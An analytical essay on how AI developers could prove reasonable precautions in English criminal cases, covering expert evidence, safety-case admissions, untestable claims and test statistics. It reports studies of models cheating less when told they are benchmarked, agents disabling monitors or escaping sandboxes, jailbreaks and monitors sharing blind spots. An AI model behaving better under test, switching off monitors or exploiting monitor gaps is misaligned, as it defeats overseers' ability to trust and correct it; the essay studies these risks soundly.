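Working for one side does not automatically disqualify an expert. In *R v Stubbs* (2006), a bank employee was accused of conspiring to defraud the bank through its online system. The court allowed another employee to give expert evidence about how the system worked, provided the jury knew about the witness's position. The bank was the victim in that case, whereas an AI developer's engineer would be trying to save their employer from a conviction, and might own shares in it. A court could admit the engineer's evidence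 and still expect the jury to treat it cautiously.

The engineer does not need to be an expert to describe what they did, because a statement such as "I ran the program on 4,000 excessive doses" is ordinary factual evidence. Saying that those tests show the system is safe is expert opinion, which the developer should ideally get from somebody outside the company.

Judges must also consider whether an expert's methods are reliable. For new techniques, the CPS cites four questions from *Lundy v R* (2013), a Privy Council case:

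- Can anyone test the technique, or has somebody already done so?
- Have other experts reviewed it, and has somebody published it?
- What is its error rate, or are there standards for using it?
- Do people in the field generally accept it?

Some AI tests would do badly on the third question, because researchers can measure how often a test misses a model's hidden tendency to deceive only by using models whose tendencies they already know. Even so, the CPS expects courts to exclude expert evidence only rarely. The jury will usually hear the developer's expert and then the prosecution's expert disagreeing.

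The prosecution's expert may never have worked with the developer's model. In a 2008 case about a speed detector, the High Court held that a defence expert's lack of recent experience with the device affected only the weight of the evidence. Prosecutors could therefore call an academic, an outside evaluator or a former employee of another developer. The developer would point out what the expert had never seen. That criticism would be more convincing if the developer had offered the expert access to the model.

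### Reasonable care when nobody can see inside

No English criminal court has decided how a developer can prove it took reasonable precautions with a system its engineers cannot fully explain. The closest guidance comes from civil law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not bind the courts. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* notes that the draft did not consider criminal law.

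The Taskforce looks at what people did around the opaque part. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that where software has learned its own way of working, courts would probably focus on the data its developers gave it and how they tested its output. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* adds the design of guardrails and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. A safety case that covers only the finished model's test scores would leave out much of this.

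A negligence claim may also fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as expecting developers or deployers to be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Because this test concerns the kind of act, a developer that could foresee an agent escaping from its sandbox would not be excused by failing to foresee the particular flaw the agent used.

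Missing records can count against a defendant in civil cases. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a claim about hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Taskforce suggests this approach could apply to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but did not.

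Prosecutors could not easily use that rule to prove their own part of a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt. They would not need it for any part that the developer has the legal burden of proving, because the developer loses on that part if missing records leave the jury undecided.

Experiments may fill some of the gaps. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the Taskforce's suggestion that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's database, and the developer has kept the same model version, instructions and settings. An expert runs the task 1,000 times. The agent deletes the database in 40 runs without a second monitor and in 2 runs with one. The jury then knows the monitor would have prevented most such accidents, but it still has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have thought of running that experiment,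 or installing the monitor, before the accident.

### How the document can convict

A company's own safety case may be the best evidence against it. HSE advises that a court can treat a damaging statement as an admission by the company if an officer made it with the board's authority. If the signed safety case includes the sentence "users can get around this filter", the prosecution hardly needs an expert to prove that the company knew about the weakness.

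The list of hazards in a safety case could help prosecutors prove the material risk that *Chargot* requires in a workplace safety prosecution. Where prosecutors must specify what the developer should have done, as *Kirk* required in Australia, they could draw on the developer's own record of the precautions it rejected.

When a statement is partly an admission and partly an excuse, English courts admit both parts as evidence, which helps the developer somewhat. The prosecution cannot show the jury that the company rejected a second monitor without also showing the reason given in the next sentence. Jurors may still find the admission easier to believe than the excuse.

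Jurors may also dislike the reasoning in a safety case. In a 1973 memo, the General Motors engineer Edward Ivey estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost about $2.40 per car, multiplying up to 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and dividing by 41 million cars. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo against the company, and in 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six $4.9 billion, which the judge later cut to about $1.2 billion. HSE expects British companies to make broadly similar calculations, but that may not persuade a jury that has seen photographs of burns.

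### Whether to write less

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. They consider it a mistake to tell engineers to write less, though lawyers who remember such cases have a reason to do so. They recommend a safety case for each major model release, which should include any unexpected capabilities that appeared during training.

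Kierans and colleagues begin with American negligence law. In a 1932 case, a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A company that follows common practice can therefore still be found negligent. Kierans and colleagues argue that judges could also treat a voluntary standard, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of reasonable practice. One of the framework's suggested actions is a plan to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risk, and a developer that has such a plan should be able to prove it.

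Kierans and colleagues draw their evidence that documentation reduces liability mainly from the nuclear industry, where researchers consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. A comparison of court outcomes for companies with good and poor documentation would be much stronger evidence than these informed opinions. Kierans and colleagues also accept that secrecy may give some firms a short-term advantage. A developer that documents a serious danger and then ignores it does not reduce its liability.

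Their argument works better under a reverse burden than in the negligence cases they discuss, where the claimant has to prove carelessness and thin records may help the company. But a large developer has to worry about both. The safety case that would protect it from conviction in London could help a claimant win damages in California. The company's lawyers will probably think about California first, because civil claims already exist there and the criminal offence does not.

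A&O Shearman identifies a similar problem with software updates. A company that sends out safety fixes may be more likely to owe its users a duty of care, which seems to give it a reason not to send them. The firm thinks the greater risk is leaving a known fault unfixed, which makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely. The same reasoning favours writing a safety case, provided it leads engineers to find and fix faults.

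### When the false statement is the crime

Parliament can also discourage silence by punishing companies that mislead the regulator, as the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does for self-driving vehicles. Section 24 applies to a company that is, or wants to be, legally responsible for how such a vehicle drives, or licensed to oversee journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is in charge.

The company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the rules or an official notice require. Information counts as relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Anyone who destroys, alters or suppresses required information to stop the government getting an accurate account also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

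Suppose a company reports that its vehicles detect 99.9 per cent of pedestrians at night, but its tests found 98 per cent. The company can be guilty even if no vehicle hits anyone. If it had accurately reported 98 per cent and a vehicle had then killed a pedestrian, it would not have committed this offence. Section 25 creates an aggravated offence for cases involving death or serious injury, but that too depends on the company having given false information or withheld information, so neither section makes it a crime merely to put a dangerous vehicle on the road.

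A company accused of giving false information or failing to provide it has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. This is the wording of British consumer law. The company has to show how it checked its figures, who approved the report and how it corrected mistakes. These precautions are different from those in a safety case, so a record of better brakes or sensors would not help. The defence is not available to anyone who deliberately destroyed or suppressed information.

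Individuals can be liable too. The company must nominate a person to be responsible for the information, and under section 26 of the Act that person also commits the offence if the company does. The nominated person has a separate defence of reasonable precautions and due diligence, which they must prove themselves. The court ignores the company's defence when deciding that person's liability, so the individual could be convicted even if the company is acquitted. Section 27 extends liability to senior managers who consented to the company's offence or connived at it.

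These sections did not come into force when the Act became law in May 2024. The government has been aiming to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027, so prosecutors probably cannot use these sections yet.

An equivalent offence for frontier AI would make it riskier to distort the truth in a safety case, but only if a rule required the developer to send one to a regulator. The rule would also have to specify what the safety case must include, such as the precautions the developer rejected. Otherwise a cautious company could stay within the law by submitting a short document that contained only true statements.

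## Spotting claims that cannot be tested and text that fits any system

Making it an offence to give false safety information discourages lying, but it may encourage developers to be vague. A statement such as "we take a robust approach to safety" is hard to prove false, so a developer risks little by sending it to a regulator. But it doesn't help the developer prove that it took reasonable precautions. A court can identify such statements with two simple tests that require no knowledge of AI.

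### What would have shown the claim to be false?

For the first test, the court asks what observation would have shown a claim to be false, and whether anyone looked for it before release. If no observation could have done so, the claim is unfalsifiable. If such an observation was possible but nobody looked for it, the claim may be true, but the developer had little reason to believe it.

*Safety Cases*, a post on a mailing list for system safety engineers, similarly recommends asking which tests would be good enough to reveal the problem if the system lacked the properties it needs.

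Here are three claims about Heron, an invented AI agent that answers email and pays bills for small businesses.

| Weak wording | Why it fails | Testable rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of dangerous intent." | A developer that ran no tests could truthfully write the same sentence. | "We gave Heron 2,000 tasks that it could finish faster by switching off its monitor. It never tried to. One attempt would have stopped the release." |
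| "Heron's payment controls are designed to prevent fraud." | Controls that failed every time would still fit this description. | "An outside team sent Heron 500 fake invoices, and it paid none. We had agreed to delay the release if it paid more than two." |
| "Heron generally stays within its permissions." | "Generally" could mean one lapse in a million actions or one in five. | "In a 30-day trial, firewall logs that Heron could not edit showed no connection outside the 12 approved addresses." |

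The first claim is an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues allow an exception if the argument's author can point to a thorough enough search that found nothing. The rewrite describes such a search and replaces "intent", which nobody can observe, with an observable action.

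The rewrite does not prove that Heron is harmless. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), who study self-driving cars, point out that passing a set of tests shows only that a system is free of the bugs those tests can find. But the prosecution's expert can now criticise the 2,000 tasks and the developer's expert can defend them, which neither could do with the original sentence.

Some claims pass this test only in theory. If a developer claims that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in ten million, the main observation that would count against the claim is the catastrophe itself. The developer therefore has to support it with smaller claims that somebody could have refuted before release.

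### Changing the name of the model

For the second test, the court replaces the model's name with another model's and checks whether the passage still seems true. If it does, the passage is boilerplate and contains nothing specific to the model at issue.

The claim "Experienced experts rigorously tested Heron" would probably be true of any commercial model. A more useful version might read: "Eight testers spent 300 hours trying to make Heron reveal customers' passwords. They succeeded four times, always by hiding instructions in calendar invitations. Heron no longer follows instructions in invitations, and 100 further attempts failed." This version could hardly describe another product, and disclosing the four successful attempts makes it more believable.

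"Heron has industry-leading safeguards" is worse, because every developer could say the same about its own system and they could not all be right. The developer could instead write: "Heron cannot pay more than £200 without a person's approval. In March we checked five rival agents, and two had a limit that low." Even this would not be enough under section 40, since a company can be ahead of a careless industry and still leave out a reasonably practicable precaution.

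"We continuously monitor Heron and respond promptly to emerging risks" would also fit another system if the name were changed. The developer could instead write, "A person checks every alert from Heron's payment monitor within 15 minutes. The trial produced 212 alerts, and the slowest check took 13 minutes."

Some standard text is harmless. If a developer runs one filter on all its models, it can describe the filter in the same words for each. But the claim that the filter works on Heron needs results from Heron, so the developer cannot copy it from an earlier safety case. A careless author can defeat the test by adding the model's name and a few irrelevant figures, so a court should use both tests.

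Researchers have scored defeaters in a similar way. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) builds on a set of 171 AI-written defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers gave each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or did not comply, 1 if it was present but generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. A developer can now generate a long list of defeaters in minutes, so the length of the list is poor evidence that anyone thought hard about the system.

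### Looking for reasons to say yes

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Critics worry that people writing such an argument will collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists two further criticisms by Leveson: companies often write the safety case after finishing the system, when it can no longer influence the design, and they may treat it as paperwork.

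Writing a safety case late makes confirmation bias worse because by then everyone wants to hear that the system is ready. The railways still have this problem. In conference slides from the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers (IRSE, 2019), a safety manager who had asked for evidence throughout development still found the work concentrated in the last weeks or even days.

Leveson's remedy is to require a specific process. In a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that a company following such a process does not choose which information the regulator sees, so confirmation bias cannot affect the choice. But someone still has to decide whether the process is good enough. As Wilkinson replies, detailed rules imply that companies will be safe if they follow them, and that is just as hard to prove.

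Tim Kelly, whose research at the University of York in the 1990s helped to establish the modern safety case method, complained in 2008 of "safety case shelf-ware", meaning documents that sit unused after approval. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also cites Kelly's article on the imbalance of skills between the people who develop safety cases and the people who assess them. With frontier AI, the assessor will often know less than the author, and may accept a vague claim because they don't know what to ask about it.

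### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

Greenwell and colleagues studied how common bad reasoning was in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available examples and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read all three, marked the faulty reasoning they found, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Found by both | Final total |
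|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

One claim in the first safety case was that there was enough direct evidence to show the training design for flight crews was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity. The other three were that someone had specified parts of the training. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it cites the existence of a filter policy as evidence that the filter works.

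The airspace case had a different gap. It argued that each region was safe and concluded that the whole airspace was too, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. The messages between OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face break-in show why it could also be wrong to conclude that a group of AI agents is safe because each agent is.

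The total of 45 needs careful interpretation because 15 of the 29 fallacies in the first case were repetitions of a single faulty step, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. The researchers also chose the three safety cases for readability, so the results cannot show how common fallacies are in general. A fallacy in the argument does not mean that the system is dangerous.

Greenwell and colleagues drew on their findings and five existing lists to compile 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, including vagueness, false precision and appeals to common practice. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety cases do not contain it, which a criminal court could not assume.

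### Whether reviewers notice

The two reviewers independently spotted the same fallacy only eight times out of 45, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated step after the first few examples. But they also disagreed about which passages in the first safety case were ambiguous or misleading. Each found two, and none were the same.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for flawed arguments, some with the new list and some without it. A court could use the results of such trials to decide how much weight to give a reviewer's approval. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation an author uses changes the structure of the argument. The experiment did not test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

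Reviewers are likely to miss things. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewing a safety case takes considerable expertise, and its writers may wrongly assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. Reviewers sometimes have to find the argument in the documents before they can assess it.

Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that BlackBerry QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system, which is certified for use in cars, in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe. They could say that a claim was wrong, the evidence was wrong, or the evidence did not support the claim. This uncovered more than twenty problems that earlier work had missed. Some took so long to fix that the company sent the certification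 body thirteen formal requests to continue in the meantime.

One problem involved a rule requiring programmers to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted code for review. When the company asked whether they followed the rule, they said yes, and a spot check supported this. The company then asked whether they could think of a time when somebody had not followed it. Some said that people did not always publish new results after revising their code. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

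QNX had no comparison group, and any fresh review might have found some of these problems. Still, an AI developer could ask its engineers the same question in an afternoon, and should do so because a prosecutor might later ask it.

### Is the method at fault, or the people using it?

Defenders of safety cases accept most of these criticisms but blame poor practice. Hawkins argues that engineers need a better process, not new notations or software. In this process, the author lists and addresses possible challenges to each step of the argument before moving to the next. Independent reviewers then examine the result. Hawkins also separates the argument about how the company controls each hazard from the reasons for trusting the evidence, because mixing them produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose the main point.

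Hawkins demonstrates the process on an insulin pump. The example shows how the process works, but not that it produces better safety cases. Wilkinson offers a different safeguard against confirmation bias, a regulator with the skill and standing to challenge what companies write. That may work in the North Sea, but most frontier AI developers have no such regulator for their safety cases.

The defence also becomes unfalsifiable if every bad safety case is put down to bad practice, because then no number of bad safety cases could count against the method. The engineer Matthew Squair wrote in the same *NYTimes* discussion (Squair, 2014) that he had changed sides repeatedly before deciding against safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who broadly support safety cases, respond better than most defenders. They want researchers to set out rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers'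 work, including unfavourable ones, and then find out which fits best.

### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Habli and colleagues call the existing evidence for safety cases poor. They discuss seven benefits that Rinehart collected in 2017 from publications and interviews. One is that safety cases provide a practical and robust way to establish due diligence. An AI developer on trial would want to make this claim. But Rinehart's review included very little systematic experimental or observational work, and Habli and colleagues consider the seven claims too broad to study easily. They add that poor evidence does not show that safety cases fail, since researchers struggle to measure the effect of almost any safety activity.

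Accident figures from the offshore industry, which should provide the best evidence, show very little about whether safety cases work. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil and gas, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, who spent ten years in HSE's offshore division and helped develop its safety case regime, objects that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim. But the data Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show whether it improved safety. Major accidents are too rare to compare easily, and injury rates from everyday accidents are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

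Wilkinson relies more on a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions about safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a document may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

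Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, believe the offshore regime has drifted from what Lord Cullen intended. Operators originally used the safety case to challenge their own designs and working practices. Thompson and Taylor argue that many people now see it as a box-ticking exercise that produces documents of 800 to 1,000 pages. Between 1992 and 2015, the number of safety case regulations grew from 17 to 41. Operators may have to cover room temperatures and washbasins in a document meant to address fires and explosions.

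Thompson and Taylor rely mainly on professional experience and a "growing perception", and do not show that accidents increased as the documents grew. They want to reform the regime, not abolish it. Their proposals include a shorter version for the workforce and more links to other documents, and they warn against standard templates. Adding links conflicts with HSE's rule that a safety case must be self-contained. HSE's rule is safer for a court, because a linked database may have changed by the time of the trial.

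Their account helps explain where boilerplate comes from. A regulator issues a checklist for each specialist, and the operator writes something under every heading, even those that don't matter on that platform. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. Haddon-Cave called a similar problem in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "paper safety". The headings that European rules set for AI model reports could have the same effect.

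### Testing a real AI safety case

AI researchers have begun to make similar criticisms. Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming shows both this problem and why it is useful to write an argument down.

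Barrett and colleagues found that the document did not define "severe harm", so nobody could say which events would prove the claim false. To review the document, they had to define the term themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The document also did not explain what behaviour by the model would invalidate the argument, although the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google DeepMind was working to improve.

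One step in the argument was specific enough to test, namely that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Google DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They then looked for counterexamples themselves. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

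CrowdStrike's update is a stronger counterexample than Knight's loss, which falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. The update caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Both events were accidents, not sabotage. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the model's test results gave moderate support to claims about the tasks it had attempted, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use.

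Six people spent about four months of combined working time on the review. They judged the document by the standards for a release decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research. A vaguer document would have been harder to criticise, but it would also have given Google DeepMind fewer specific claims to defend.

### Thresholds that move

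A developer can satisfy both tests and still mislead a court by changing its threshold. Suppose a developer decides in March to release its next agent only if the agent completes fewer than 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. In May the agent completes 26 per cent. In June the risk owner signs a safety case that reports the score as 26 per cent, "below our threshold of 30 per cent".

The sentence is true, specific to the agent and apparently testable. But if the developer would have raised the threshold above whatever the agent scored, no result could have stopped the release. A court can discover this only by comparing the June version with earlier drafts.

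Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. For example, the engineers might discover that the answers to a third of the tasks had been published online, so the score exaggerated the agent's ability. The developer should then keep the old threshold in the document, explain the change, and have someone outside the team approve the new threshold, preferably before anyone sees further results.

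Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which shows that new evidence could count against the earlier claim. But without numbers or definitions for these risk levels, an outsider cannot tell how many more incidents would have raised the assessment to "moderate".

### Nothing proved

Barrett and colleagues judge evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. By the same reasoning, an untestable claim does not help a defendant meet a legal burden.

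Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Heron's developer took reasonable precautions. In the safety case, the developer writes that it "takes a robust approach to safety", but a careless developer would be just as likely to write that. The probability stays at 40 per cent, and the jury must convict.

Now suppose the jury hears that Heron paid none of the 500 fake invoices. If 95 per cent of careful developers would have got that result but only 30 per cent of careless ones, the odds that the developer was careful rise from 40:60 to 38:18 (40 × 0.95 against 60 × 0.30). That is a probability of about 68 per cent, which is enough for an acquittal. Jurors will not do this calculation, but they can see that only one of the two statements helps to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

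The prosecution can ask the risk owner what would have changed their mind about releasing Heron, without having to prove that the vague sentence is false. If the risk owner cannot answer, the developer can still call engineers to describe tests that the safety case left out, but the jury will wonder why nobody wrote them down.

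## Judging how much the test results prove

Heron's developer can show that the agent paid none of 500 fake invoices in a test. But Heron's customers will receive many more fake invoices than that, and the court has to decide how much the test proves about the ones it didn't include.

### The rule of three

If a system passes n trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule follows because a system that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

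A run of 300 trials without a failure supports only the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To support a claim of "less than one in a million" at the same confidence, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that a system that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 trials, not the chance that the tested system is that unreliable.

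Multiplying the upper bound by the number of uses gives the amount of harm that a clean test result cannot rule out. The yearly usage figures here are invented.

| Clean test | Upper bound on failure rate | Yearly uses | Failures a year that the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron paid none of 500 fake invoices | 0.6% | 200,000 fake invoices | 1,200 |
| The hospital program blocked all 4,000 excessive doses | 0.075% | 20,000 excessive doses | 15 |
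| An agent never tried to escape in 10,000 runs | 0.03% | 1,000,000 runs | 300 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, so a prosecutor could not use the table to show that Heron had paid 1,200 fake invoices. The developer also could not use the test to show that Heron had not paid them.

Heron's developer had agreed to delay the release only if Heron paid more than two of the 500 invoices. By the same arithmetic, two failures would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.3 per cent, or 2,500 fake invoices paid a year. A jury might doubt that a careful company would have accepted that risk.

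Running more trials is itself a precaution. If each trial costs 10p, going from 300 trials to 30,000 costs about £3,000 and lowers the upper bound from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Under section 40, a developer that stopped at 300 would struggle to explain why. Stopping early is easier to justify for agents that work for hours, because at £20 a run, three million runs would cost £60 million.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers make 3,000 invoices by changing the names on ten templates, they have closer to ten trials than 3,000. The developer must also report every batch. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials in a batch, so a developer that ran 20 such batches would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one batch without a failure to put in its safety case.

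### The limits of testing

Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures on airliners to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand computers running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, and found that these still required far too much testing.

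Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that someone who starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another should give a system that has never failed only about an even chance of running equally long again without a failure. For Heron, the chance of handling another 500 fake invoices without paying one would be 501/1,001, or almost exactly 50 per cent.

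A developer can offer stronger evidence if it understands how the system works. The hospital's checking program only compares two numbers, so a reviewer who has read the code can see that it will treat the next excessive dose like the previous 4,000. That is much stronger evidence than the 4,000 tests alone. Nobody can read a frontier model in this way, so it is usually easier to prove that a simple safeguard around a model works than to prove that the model itself will behave safely.

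### Safeguards that fail together

A developer may reply that none of its safeguards has to be nearly perfect, because an accident would require all of them to fail at once. Suppose Heron is trained to refuse suspicious payments, a filter screens its incoming email, and a monitor reviews each payment before it goes out. Each safeguard misses 1 per cent of fake invoices. If the failures are independent, all three will miss only one fake invoice in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

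Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures share a cause that defeats all three, such as a copy of a real supplier's invoice with only the bank account changed. The three then fail together about once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.01). Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change the figure.

The difference can decide whether a further precaution was reasonably practicable. Suppose there are 200,000 fake invoices a year, and a customer loses £5,000 each time one is paid. For £100,000 a year, the developer could have someone phone the supplier whenever bank details change, which would prevent almost all the remaining losses. If the safeguards fail independently, the expected loss is £1,000 a year, so the calls would cost 100 times their benefit and the developer could defend leaving them out. If the safeguards share a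 cause of failure, the expected loss is £1 million, so the calls would cost a tenth of their benefit and the developer could not defend leaving them out.

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming this when the required reliability is extremely high. They also found the subjective arguments for the assumption too weak.

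AI developers have particular reason to worry about shared weaknesses because they commonly use one frontier model to monitor another. Two models that learned from similar data may miss the same tricks. A developer can check for this with little effort by collecting 1,000 fake invoices that got past the filter and showing them to the monitor. An independent monitor would miss about 10. If it misses 100, the developer should not multiply the two failure rates.

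### Whether the test resembled real use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will encounter after release. With AI, ensuring this is often harder than running a large number of trials.

Testers sometimes change the conditions deliberately. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested whether OpenAI's newest models could break into a well-defended simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. Such a test is good for finding out what a model can do, but a developer would need separate evidence that its safeguards stop users from getting the model to do it.

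Test results can also be misleading if testers try each question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related questions, the average fell to 86 per cent.

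Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these are not everyday failure rates. The gap still matters for an agent that has to be right many times in a row. If Heron handled each invoice correctly 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get through 20 invoices without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the exam, so a developer whose customers send scanned invoices should not rely on tests that used typed ones.

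### Models that recognise a test

Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave better in it than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, and found that all six did worse in the tests.

Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was meant to measure did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions, and the gap in performance was largest for models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

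A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same sentence barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The result may also fit with the OpenAI findings, since the added sentence hinted at what the test measured.

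A court therefore cannot assume that a test made the model look either safer or more dangerous than it was, but it can ask whether the developer measured the difference. Heron never tried to switch off its monitor in 2,000 test tasks, which gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on its rate of attempts. If Heron misbehaved five times as often when it did not suspect a test, roughly the difference peralice found, the upper bound for real use would be 0.75 per cent.

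### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate describes what happens when inputs arrive more or less at random, but fraudsters choose their inputs. If one of them discovers a layout that Heron always pays, others may be copying it within a week. The 500 clean trials would be no evidence against such a layout unless the outside team had also looked for one.

For this kind of threat, the amount of skilled work needed to break the safeguard is a better measure. According to a British government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find an all-purpose ("universal") jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40 times. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

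Those findings support a developer's claim that it took precautions, because making an attack take hours instead of minutes will put off many casual attackers. But a developer that knew skilled testers could always get through would also need to explain what it had done to limit the damage from a successful attack.

### What a monitor cannot see

Developers often support their claims with logs showing that a monitor raised no alarms. A clean log can mean that no incident occurred or that the monitor missed one. If a monitor catches a fraction d of incidents, the rule of three's upper bound on the incident rate becomes 3/(n × d), where n is the number of runs. With a monitor that catches half of incidents, 10,000 runs without an alarm give the same bound as 5,000 runs with a monitor that catches them all, so the upper bound doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per cent. Because incidents can go undetected,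 AISI treats its counts of models cheating in tests as lower bounds.

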